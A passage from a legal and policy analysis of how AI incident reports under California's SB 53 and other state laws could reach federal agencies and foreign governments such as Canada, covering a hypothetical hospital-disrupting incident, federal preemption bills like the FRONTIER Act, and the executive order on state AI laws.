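Public health reporting relies less on compulsion. State laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to state or local health departments. The states then voluntarily notify the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), using a list they helped write. They have agreed to report the most urgent diseases within four hours. States have good reason to take part because the CDC has specialized laboratories and can tell them whether other states are seeing the same illness.

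The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations cover the last step. They require a country to assess a potentially serious event within 48 hours, and to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. The United States accepted the rules in 2006 with a reservation that it would carry them out in a way consistent with federalism. Reporting under the rules can be fast. On April 15 and 17, 2009, the CDC identified a new influenza virus, which went on to cause a pandemic, in samples from two children in Southern California. The United States reported the cases to the WHO on April 18.

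The United States no longer appears to have a duty to notify the WHO of an outbreak. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The International Health Regulations bind WHO members, and other countries only if they accept them separately. The CDC still receives reports from the states, but it can now choose whether to tell other governments what it learns.

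The day after the United States withdrew from the World Health Organization (WHO), Governor Gavin Newsom responded by announcing that California had joined the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, a group of health institutions that the WHO coordinates. Illinois later joined too. No court seems to have considered whether a state may do this, but it suggests that states might also try to warn other countries about AI risks themselves if they couldn't rely on federal officials to pass on their reports.

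No equivalent of the IAEA or the WHO exists for AI incidents, and no treaty requires the United States to warn its neighbors about them. But the health system shows that states can send reports to a federal agency voluntarily and on time if they get something in return. CAISI could offer Cal OES technical help in interpreting a report, which would probably do more to encourage the state to share reports than pressure from the task force.

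### An incident on February 1, 2027

An example with dates makes the gaps easier to see. Suppose the San Francisco laboratory loses control of one of its models at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027. The model disrupts hospitals in Oakland and Toronto, injuring patients in both cities. The laboratory also offers the model in New York and Illinois, so all three state laws could apply. The second column applies if the laboratory discovers the incident the same morning, and the third applies if it finds out 30 days later, perhaps from a hospital.

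| Authority | Deadline if discovered on day 0 | Deadline if discovered on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate emergency authority, if people are still in imminent danger | February 2 (day 1) | March 4 (day 31) |
| New York's DFS office | February 4 (day 3) | March 6 (day 33) |
| Illinois agencies, if the reporting duty has begun | February 4 (day 3) | March 6 (day 33) |
| Cal OES | February 16 (day 15) | March 18 (day 45) |
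| CISA, CAISI or the task force | None | None |
| Canadian government | None, unless a Canadian agency is the emergency authority | None, with the same exception |

The earliest deadline for telling any authority is therefore February 2, and it applies only if someone remains in danger. The laboratory could meet it by calling the police in Oakland, even though a call to Toronto might be just as sensible. There is no fixed latest date for notifying any authority, because the state deadlines start only when the laboratory learns of the incident.

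If Cal OES receives the report on February 16, it could email CISA that afternoon, and CISA could call the Canadian government the same day. Cal OES could also study the trade secret question until April, and CISA could then file the report and do nothing. Both outcomes would comply with SB 53.

Deadlines borrowed from the other relays would make a large difference. Suppose each state had 24 hours to tell a federal agency, which then had 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to warn affected countries. The agency would have to warn Canada by February 8 if the report came through New York, and by February 20 if it came through California. A warning by February 8 might help a hospital that was still under attack. The California date is later almost entirely because of the state's 15-day deadline, which the federal government cannot shorten by ordering Cal OES to hurry.

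### When the laboratory calls Canada itself

The quickest route is for the laboratory to telephone the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security without going through any government office in the United States. The laboratory knows more about its model than anyone else does and could call on the first day, and SB 53 would not prevent the call.

An executive might worry about the Logan Act. Congress passed it in 1799 after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to France on his own to try to settle a dispute between France and the United States. The act makes it a crime for an American citizen to communicate with a foreign government without authority to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat US measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Only two people are known to have been indicted under the act, in 1803 and 1852, and neither was convicted.

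Telling Canada how to recognize an attack on its hospitals does not come close to violating the Logan Act, since there is no dispute with the United States and no American measure to defeat. The act would be a little more relevant if an executive told Chinese officials about an accident to change their position in the AI dialogue. Even then, a prosecution would be surprising, because the act's broad wording raises serious free speech problems and prosecutors have not used it for more than 170 years.

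The Commerce Department's export controls restrict some technical information as well as physical goods, and an email can count as an export. But the rules mostly concern information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A description of when an attack happened and what it did is unlikely to be covered, and exports to Canada are exempt from most licensing requirements anyway.

Commerce's export controls on some technology related to hacking tools exclude "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for fixing it. The laboratory could probably tell Canadian responders in considerable detail how the attack worked, but it should not attach the attacking software or the model's weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the most powerful closed models to many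 countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but other controls could still apply, depending on the model and the recipient.

The answer depends much more on the report's content when the incident involves weapons. If a model had given someone expert help with a nerve agent, the transcript might contain controlled technology. The developer would need legal advice before sending it to the Canadian government, and sending it to the Chinese or Iranian government could be a serious crime. Under the June 2026 order, federal officials may also share their classified assessments of a model's hacking ability with its developer. The developer could tell Canada what its own engineers had found but not what the NSA had told it.

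The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice under the act sets a five-day deadline for the initial report of a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights. A San Francisco laboratory that had signed the code might have to report a theft to the AI Office within a week without having to report it to California.

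## Bills in Congress to replace state AI reporting laws, 2025 to 2026

Information passes unreliably from San Francisco to Ottawa, mainly because California may, but need not, pass its report to the federal government. Congress could remove that step by requiring developers to report to a federal agency. The bills proposed in 2026 would do this and displace some or all of the state laws. The 2025 attempts would have stopped states from regulating AI but would not have required any reports to the federal government.

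### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget and tax bill by one vote. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that treated AI like other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. A law aimed at AI developers, such as the later SB 53, would have fit neither exception. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no.

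Republicans were using a procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority but excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. A plain ban on state laws would probably have broken that rule. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband networks. The later version applied to a new $500 million fund, and a state that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for state broadband projects.

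On June 29, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness. But even an exempt law could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics objected that this condition would undo much of the exemptions' effect. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

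Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Blackburn argued that Congress should not block state protections for children and artists before passing its own. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress opposing the House version, and 17 Republican governors had objected in defense of their states' right to legislate. Supporters had argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies competing with China. The vote understates support for the provision, because Cruz and others voted to remove it only after the compromise had collapsed.

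No state had a frontier reporting law in force at the time. Under the House text, California could have passed SB 53 that September but could not have enforced it until 2035. No federal agency would have received the reports instead, so Canada would have learned only what the laboratories chose to tell it. The Senate version would have interfered less with the flow of information to foreign governments, since California could have turned down the broadband money and kept its law.

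### The attempt to use the defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 with the annual defense authorization bill. Congress passes this bill almost every year, so it can carry measures that would fail alone. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said leaders were considering this approach, and Trump called for one federal standard, in either the defense bill or a separate one. SB 53 was already law by then but would not take effect until January.

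State officials from both parties objected again, as did some Republicans in Congress. In early December Scalise said leaders would look for another place for the measure, and the defense bill passed without it. Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws the following week. Republican leaders never settled on final wording, so it is impossible to know how the measure would have affected California's reports.

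### The Great American AI Act

Under the two 2025 efforts, states would have given up their laws for very little in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would create federal safety rules for frontier developers and, in exchange, suspend state laws on developing AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification among the federal rules. Developers would report to CAISI, which the draft would establish by statute.

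The draft defines a critical safety incident as unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or a failure of its risk-mitigation measures. Nobody has to be hurt, so the San Francisco laboratory would have to report the theft of its model even if the thieves had not yet used it. But the last category may be too broad. Users often trick chatbots into answering forbidden questions, and each case is arguably a failure of risk-mitigation measures. If CAISI received thousands of such reports, its staff might overlook a report of stolen weights.

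The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), warned that the draft could preempt the frontier AI laws of all three states, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading seems more likely, because the preemption section is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", and SB 53 regulates the companies that develop models.

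The draft offers foreign governments more than any other proposal does. It would require CAISI to work with American allies on testing AI systems for weaknesses, sharing best practices and building test environments. CAISI would also coordinate with foreign institutions on research and testing standards, and a separate section covers international coalitions on innovation and standards. These duties would not require CAISI to tell Canada about the stolen model, because they cover methods rather than incidents. But through this work, the office holding the report would already know its Canadian counterparts, which matters a good deal in an emergency.

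House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". An unnamed safety group quoted in a Roll Call headline thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law.

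OpenAI had published its own proposal the same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. The next House bill was fairly close to this proposal.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, in July 2026, with Trahan among its sponsors. The bill drops the June draft's sections on jobs, education and research, and takes much of its safety language from SB 53. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and receive developers' reports.

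The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York. It uses the same four categories as California and New York but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so the theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control of a model would be reportable in itself. The bill would clearly have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which Cal OES concluded was outside SB 53.

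The report would contain the same basic items that the states require, plus anything the under secretary adds by regulation. The power to add items could matter more to Canada than the deadline. For example, the under secretary could require developers to list the countries affected and the network addresses an attacker had used, which would make a brief notice detailed enough for a hospital to act on.

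Developers would also have 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report would go to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction", whereas the state laws also allow reports to a public safety agency. As under the state laws, the agency might be foreign.

Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Penalties could reach $1 million a day and, unlike New York's fines, would apply to a frontier developer of any size that failed to report an incident.

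State attorneys general could opt in to receive both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries, and those who opted in could sue developers for violations. Cal OES and New York's DFS would have no right to opt in. The attorneys general might have to wait, because they would opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" but need not write, and an under secretary who disliked state involvement could delay it by not writing them.

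The bill's timing could create a more serious gap. The under secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, but the section on state laws has no delay. If Congress enacted the bill on March 1, 2027, the system might not open until August 28. If the bill also displaced the state laws, no office would accept developers' ordinary incident reports for almost six months, though the 24-hour duty to tell the police would still apply.

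### Would "new" spare the laws already in force?

Section 9 would prevent states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Unlike the bar in the June draft, this one would not expire. Whether SB 53 would remain enforceable depends largely on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define.

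California would argue that an obligation is "new" if a state creates it after Congress passes the bill. This is the most natural meaning of the word, and it would protect SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and at least the parts of Illinois's SB 315 already in force. A developer could answer that the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and that this must refer to existing laws because a ban on adopting laws would have been enough to stop future ones. California could reply that legislators often write "adopt or enforce" out of habit, without intending the two verbs to mean different things.

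"New" could also mean additional to the federal requirements. Congress has used clearer words for this before. The medical device law bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court held that states may still enforce duties that match federal law. On this reading, California could keep a duty that matched a federal one, whatever its date, but could not demand more. A developer would argue that filing a second report with Cal OES is an extra obligation even if the contents are identical. California would answer that sending a copy to another office is a procedural obligation, not a "substantive" one.

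The bill's sponsors seem to have wanted section 9 to displace more state law than it would under either reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the section as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. Judges sometimes consult such summaries, but Congress does not vote on them, and they cannot change the bill's text. If section 9 displaced every existing state duty in the three areas, the word "new" would have no effect.

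A court could reasonably adopt any of these readings. Ordinary English supports California's reading, and the summary is the best evidence against that reading. Courts no longer resolve doubts in a state's favor when a federal statute expressly preempts state law, so California could not count on winning a close case. The sponsors could settle the question by adding one sentence about laws enacted before a certain date.

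Even the reading that favors California would prevent the state from amending SB 53. The state could probably not shorten its reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours or require developers to report stolen model weights even if no one had been hurt. It could not adopt OpenAI's proposal to broaden the law either. The standards that Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to develop would also be at risk.

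Under Section 9, the federal duty to report would apply only to developers of frontier models, but the bar on state laws would protect anyone who develops an AI model. If a company trained a dangerous hacking model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, the federal government would not require it to report an incident, and a state could not impose a new duty to do so. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so this gap would grow as companies learn to train capable models with less computing power.

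States would keep some other ways of getting information, because the bill preserves laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. These should include the unfair competition and public nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI.

### Who could tell Canada under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would improve the first half of a report's route to a foreign government, from the laboratory to a federal official. The report would reach the official within 72 hours, without first needing a decision by Cal OES. The under secretary could then call the Canadian government the same day.

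But the bill neither requires the call nor expressly permits it. It also copies SB 53's need-to-know rule. A State Department official whose job was to warn Canada should qualify for access to the reports, but a Canadian official probably would not. The bill does not even direct the under secretary to tell CISA, the federal agency most likely to be in daily contact with Canada's cyber defenders.

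Congress could fix this fairly easily. It could direct the under secretary to warn affected countries within a fixed time unless the president objected, much as the treaty on nuclear accidents requires the United States to notify its neighbors. It could also list what a warning may contain, so officials would not have to worry about trade secrets during an attack.

The attorneys general's role is harder to assess. If California's attorney general opted in, he would hold copies of federal reports, but he would probably be less free than Cal OES to write to Ottawa. The under secretary could restrict the copies by regulation, and a court would be quicker to find a conflict with federal policy once Congress had put a federal office in charge of the reports. However, the bill itself has no rule on whom he may show the copies to, and SB 53's list of recipients does not obviously apply, since it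 governs reports filed under state law.

Section 9 also affects what a state could require of developers themselves, because its definition of incident reporting includes reports to any "governmental entity". If that phrase covers foreign governments, California could not pass a law making developers notify Canada directly. It could still pass a law allowing Cal OES to share its own files with Canada, because that would impose no obligation on developers. But Cal OES would have little to share if developers no longer had to file anything with it.

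Foreign governments could get some information from documents the bill would make public. The secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to publish any final order, with redactions. The order would identify the developer and the model. A provisional order, which the secretary would not have to publish, would come first and could last 45 days. Starting by January 1, 2028, the under secretary would also send Congress and the president a yearly report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

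### Trahan's revision

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that changes section 9 to floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

This might not preserve California's incident reporting requirement, even though it appears to favor the states. SB 53 is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on incidents because it allows 15 days to report instead of 72 hours and usually requires an injury. If a court compared the two laws provision by provision, it could conclude that California's requirement fell below the federal floor. California would reply that reporting to two offices protects people more than reporting to one, whatever the deadline. New York would have a somewhat better case because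 its deadline is also 72 hours, though its definition of an incident is as narrow as California's.

States could protect themselves by copying the federal definition and deadline into their own laws. Congress could also specify that a duty to report to a state always applies in addition to the federal one. Canada could then get the same report from either a state or the federal government, though the federal government would be the more natural source.

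| Proposal | Effect on state reporting laws | Who would hold incident reports | Provision for foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | No government office | None |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Unenforceable in states that took the broadband money | Offices in states that declined it | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably displaced for three years | CAISI | Cooperation with allies on testing and standards |
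| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unclear for existing laws; no new obligations | Commerce under secretary, and attorneys general who opt in | None |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | More protective laws survive | Commerce under secretary, and states whose laws survive | Unknown until the text appears |

### One national rule or several state ones

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate is based on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law.

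Those figures cover every kind of AI law, so they are weak evidence against the three that require frontier developers to report incidents. These three laws share most of their definitions and apply to a few very rich companies. A developer that has written four items for a New York incident report can send them to California and Illinois at almost no extra cost.

Supporters of a national rule can fairly answer that the state laws may diverge. Illinois has already added annual audits, and California is working on mandatory standards. Two states could one day require incompatible safeguards for the same model, and no company can build a separate model for each state. A few large states would then set policy for the whole country, though residents of other states cannot vote in them. Unlike a state office in Sacramento, the federal government also has classified information about foreign hackers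 and the authority to warn other countries.

Defenders of the state laws point out that Congress could also have acted but has passed nothing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows developments through June 2026, describes states as laboratories of democracy. The most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled the industry's existing practices became law. CSIS suggests that these laws could be a model for a federal statute. The FRONTIER Act supports the point, since its drafters could copy definitions that state legislators had already debated.

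The better reason to keep state reporting laws after Congress adopts their approach is that federal enforcement can weaken without any change in the law. An administration that disliked the FRONTIER Act could leave the under secretary's office short of staff, or read the reports and do nothing. The value of state experiments is a weaker reason, since one could argue that once Congress adopts the result, the state laws only add paperwork. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged the Senate to set "a strong floor" and let states go further. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they argued that Congress should not give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

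The FRONTIER Act partly meets this concern by letting state attorneys general sue under federal law. This compromise is sensible for audits and safety frameworks, where conflicting state demands could be expensive, but less convincing for incident reports. Sending a state an extra copy of a report takes little work and lets the state notice if federal officials ignore a danger. A federal office with a duty to warn would be more useful to a foreign government than any number of state copies, but so far no bill has created one.

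### Prospects in the new Congress

The summer's incidents increased support for federal rules, but no law passed. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee vote on the act and wanted to add language on containing models. By the end of September, Congress was unlikely to act on AI's greatest dangers before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

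Senators were negotiating a different bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models would give federal officials a reason to collect detailed information about them, but would not by itself oblige anyone to share that information with Canada.

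Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Companies that support federal regulation may therefore disagree with safety advocates about almost everything it should contain.

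The same day Trahan released her revision, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline for "sweeping, bipartisan" AI safety legislation, the SAFE AI Act. The outline has no operative clauses, so the Act's effect on state reports, and on who may send them abroad, will depend on the bill that follows.

All of these sponsors will have to start again in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and Democrats take control of the House. A complete override of state law is then unlikely to pass the House, since House Democrats rejected even a three-year version. A federal floor that left state laws in place has better prospects there, but it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in his March 2026 framework. CCIA's members might also see little point in such a law.

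Congress could compromise by letting states keep their reporting laws but stopping them from adding audits, or by accepting a minimum standard that expires after a few years. It could also pass only a federal reporting duty and leave preemption for later, which would do the most for Canada with the least political difficulty. But preemption is what the industry wants from a federal bill, so its allies in Congress have little reason to let the popular reporting duty pass without it. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, also expected that passing a law might not be quick.

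## The executive order on state AI laws, and the agencies and courts

On December 11, 2025, without waiting for Congress to act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold some money from states that have them, and consider federal rules to replace them. The agencies missed three of the order's four fixed deadlines. Colorado has since rewritten the only state law that the order singles out, but SB 53 remains in force.

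The order complains that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct outside the state's borders. These complaints rest on a broader argument that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that "cumbersome regulation" would hurt its chances.

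The first two complaints have little to do with incident reports. Few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, and SB 53 does not set rules for what a company's model should say. The third complaint applies better to SB 53, because the law covers developers wherever they train their models.

Two of the order's provisions concern laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though it mentions neither. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. One provision directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to "disclose or report information". The other directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and cable companies, to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models.

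### Why the order cannot displace a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. Under the Supremacy Clause, it can override a state law only if the Constitution or Congress gave the president power over the subject. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman had no power to order the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Trump's order tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and calls for a bill that would preempt state laws, but it does not claim to override those laws by itself.

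A federal agency can displace state law with a binding regulation, but only where Congress has given it authority. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC tried to override state rules on how telephone companies accounted for the declining value of their equipment. The Supreme Court ruled for the states, writing that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it that power.

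The order therefore did not change what the San Francisco laboratory must send to Cal OES. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, advised companies to keep complying with state laws until a court issues an injunction, according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026).

| Part of the order | Latest known step | State laws named | Legal authority |
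|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Created in January 2026 | Colorado's in a suit the department joined; Minnesota's in a suit it supported | It can sue, but must show that a state law violates the Constitution or federal law |
| Commerce Department's list | Overdue in late April 2026 | Colorado's, in the order itself | It can publish a list, which has no legal force |
| Broadband funding condition | Guidance still missing on September 30, 2026 | Depends on the list | The 2021 infrastructure act, which does not mention state AI laws |
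| FCC proceeding | Not due until 90 days after the list appears | None | Probably a new statute |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Proposed in July 2026 | Colorado's | A binding rule within its consumer protection powers, or a new statute |
| Recommendation to Congress | Published in March 2026 | None in the order's instructions | An act of Congress |

### The litigation task force

The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and did so in a memo of January 9. The order suggests arguing that state laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations, or making any other legal argument the attorney general finds suitable. The conflict argument would be weak against SB 53, because there is hardly any federal regulation of frontier models. The task force can choose to challenge a law because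 it is inconsistent with the president's policy, but a judge could not strike down the law for that reason.

The Justice Department has backed lawsuits against two state AI laws, neither of which resembles SB 53. In April it joined a lawsuit against Colorado, which appeared to be its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). In August it filed a statement of interest supporting a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). A statement of interest gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case.

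The department set up a different AI task force in November. Dille (2026) says in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and serves as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It polices the misuse of AI, so it might want California's reports.

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

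The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. It missed that deadline and had not published the list by April 24, when Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reviewed the order's progress. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, had asked Commerce in February to include Colorado's AI Act and the RAISE Act on the list. They argued that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator".

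A listed state would become ineligible for part of the $42.45 billion that Congress provided for broadband networks in 2021. Building the networks is expected to use only about half of this money. The order's condition applies to the remaining $21 billion or so, known as non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Federal law may seriously limit the condition. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) it must state them clearly, and they must relate to the purpose of the money. The president has less freedom to set conditions than Congress does. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that refused to help enforce immigration law, because Congress had not authorized the condition.

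The order seems to address the objection that AI laws have nothing to do with broadband. It requires Commerce to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. That explanation would be hard to give for SB 53, because requiring a laboratory to send four items to Cal OES after an accident does not make it harder to lay cable.

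Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the program, wrote to Commerce's telecommunications agency in March that executive orders "do not supersede federal law" and do not let the agency withhold money Congress appropriated, as Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that the department would spend the money "according to the statute". When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked how the order fit with that statute, Lutnick said he was not "sufficiently familiar to answer".

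The agency postponed its guidance on March 6, citing the large number of comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it assigned some of the money to a new round of bidding and left other uses for a later update (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of that month, a bipartisan group of six senators was still asking for the rest of the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

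California accepted $1.4 billion in construction money in November, although it disputed federal conditions. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reports that the dispute was about net neutrality and telephone service rules, not AI.

A less noticeable provision could do more damage to the reporting laws. Agencies must consider whether they can make other discretionary grants conditional on a state's binding promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. If California made that promise, SB 53 would still require the San Francisco laboratory to report the hospital attack, but the state would not fine it for failing to do so. Cal OES would then depend on companies to report voluntarily, and so would any government hoping to get information from Cal OES.

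### A federal reporting standard from the FCC

Of the tasks the order assigns, the FCC's bears most directly on the state reporting laws. Its chairman must open a proceeding to decide whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. He must begin within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list.

The FCC's authority to displace state AI laws is doubtful. The Communications Act of 1934 lets it regulate interstate and foreign communication by wire and radio. A laboratory that trains a model in its own data center uses a network, but so does a bank, and the FCC does not regulate banks. In *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the FCC could not impose a general ban on state net neutrality laws after the agency had concluded that it lacked the power to regulate broadband in that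 way itself. Those laws applied to internet providers, and the FCC would have a harder time displacing California's rules for companies that only use the internet.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, raised similar doubts about the agencies' authority when a draft of the order leaked in November 2025. It also thought the Justice Department's interstate commerce argument would be weak against most state AI laws.

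Even if an FCC standard preempted nothing, Cal OES could choose to accept it in place of California's own incident-reporting rules. That would be better for Canada than a court fight over the FCC's powers, but an administration that wants a "minimally burdensome" standard may not write one strict enough to qualify.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a statement explaining when federal law preempts state laws that make AI models change their "truthful outputs". The statement was due in March, but the commission did not propose one until July 1. The FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments by July 31. It does not seem to have issued a final version.

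The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If customers expect a chatbot to answer as accurately as it can, the commission would consider it deceptive for the developer to secretly steer it toward some other goal, even to comply with a state law. The commission argues that federal law impliedly preempts a state law that forces a company into such deception, and gives Colorado's AI Act as its example.

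This is a conflict preemption argument. One weakness is that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about what its model aims to do, as the FTC concedes in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). If so, a company can obey both Colorado's law and the FTC Act by altering its model and disclosing that it has done so. The commission would then have to show that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act, which is harder because the act doesn't mention AI.

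A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation. The FTC can use one to describe how it intends to apply its powers, but a court does not have to agree. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's assertion that its drug-labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. A 1975 law lets the FTC make binding rules against particular deceptive practices, but the procedure is slow, and a state could still challenge the FTC's view of its own authority.

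Two civil liberties groups want the FTC to drop the proposal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), argues that companies don't deceive consumers by obeying a consumer protection law, and that the commission has no power to preempt state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2026), agrees on preemption and also objects on free speech grounds, because the commission would be deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough and could use vague standards to pressure companies informally. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even some supporters of preemption had free speech concerns or doubted that the proposal would work.

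The critics have the better argument on preemption. Even if the commission were right, the reporting laws would probably survive, because they do not require a developer to change its model's outputs. A developer can report stolen model weights to Cal OES without deceiving any customer.

### The March 2026 framework

The order's last substantive part directed two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law. The White House published the four-page recommendation on March 20, and Axios described it as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. In it, the White House asks Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models, partly on the ground that such development has implications for foreign policy and national security. A statute that followed the recommendation closely would probably displace SB 53.

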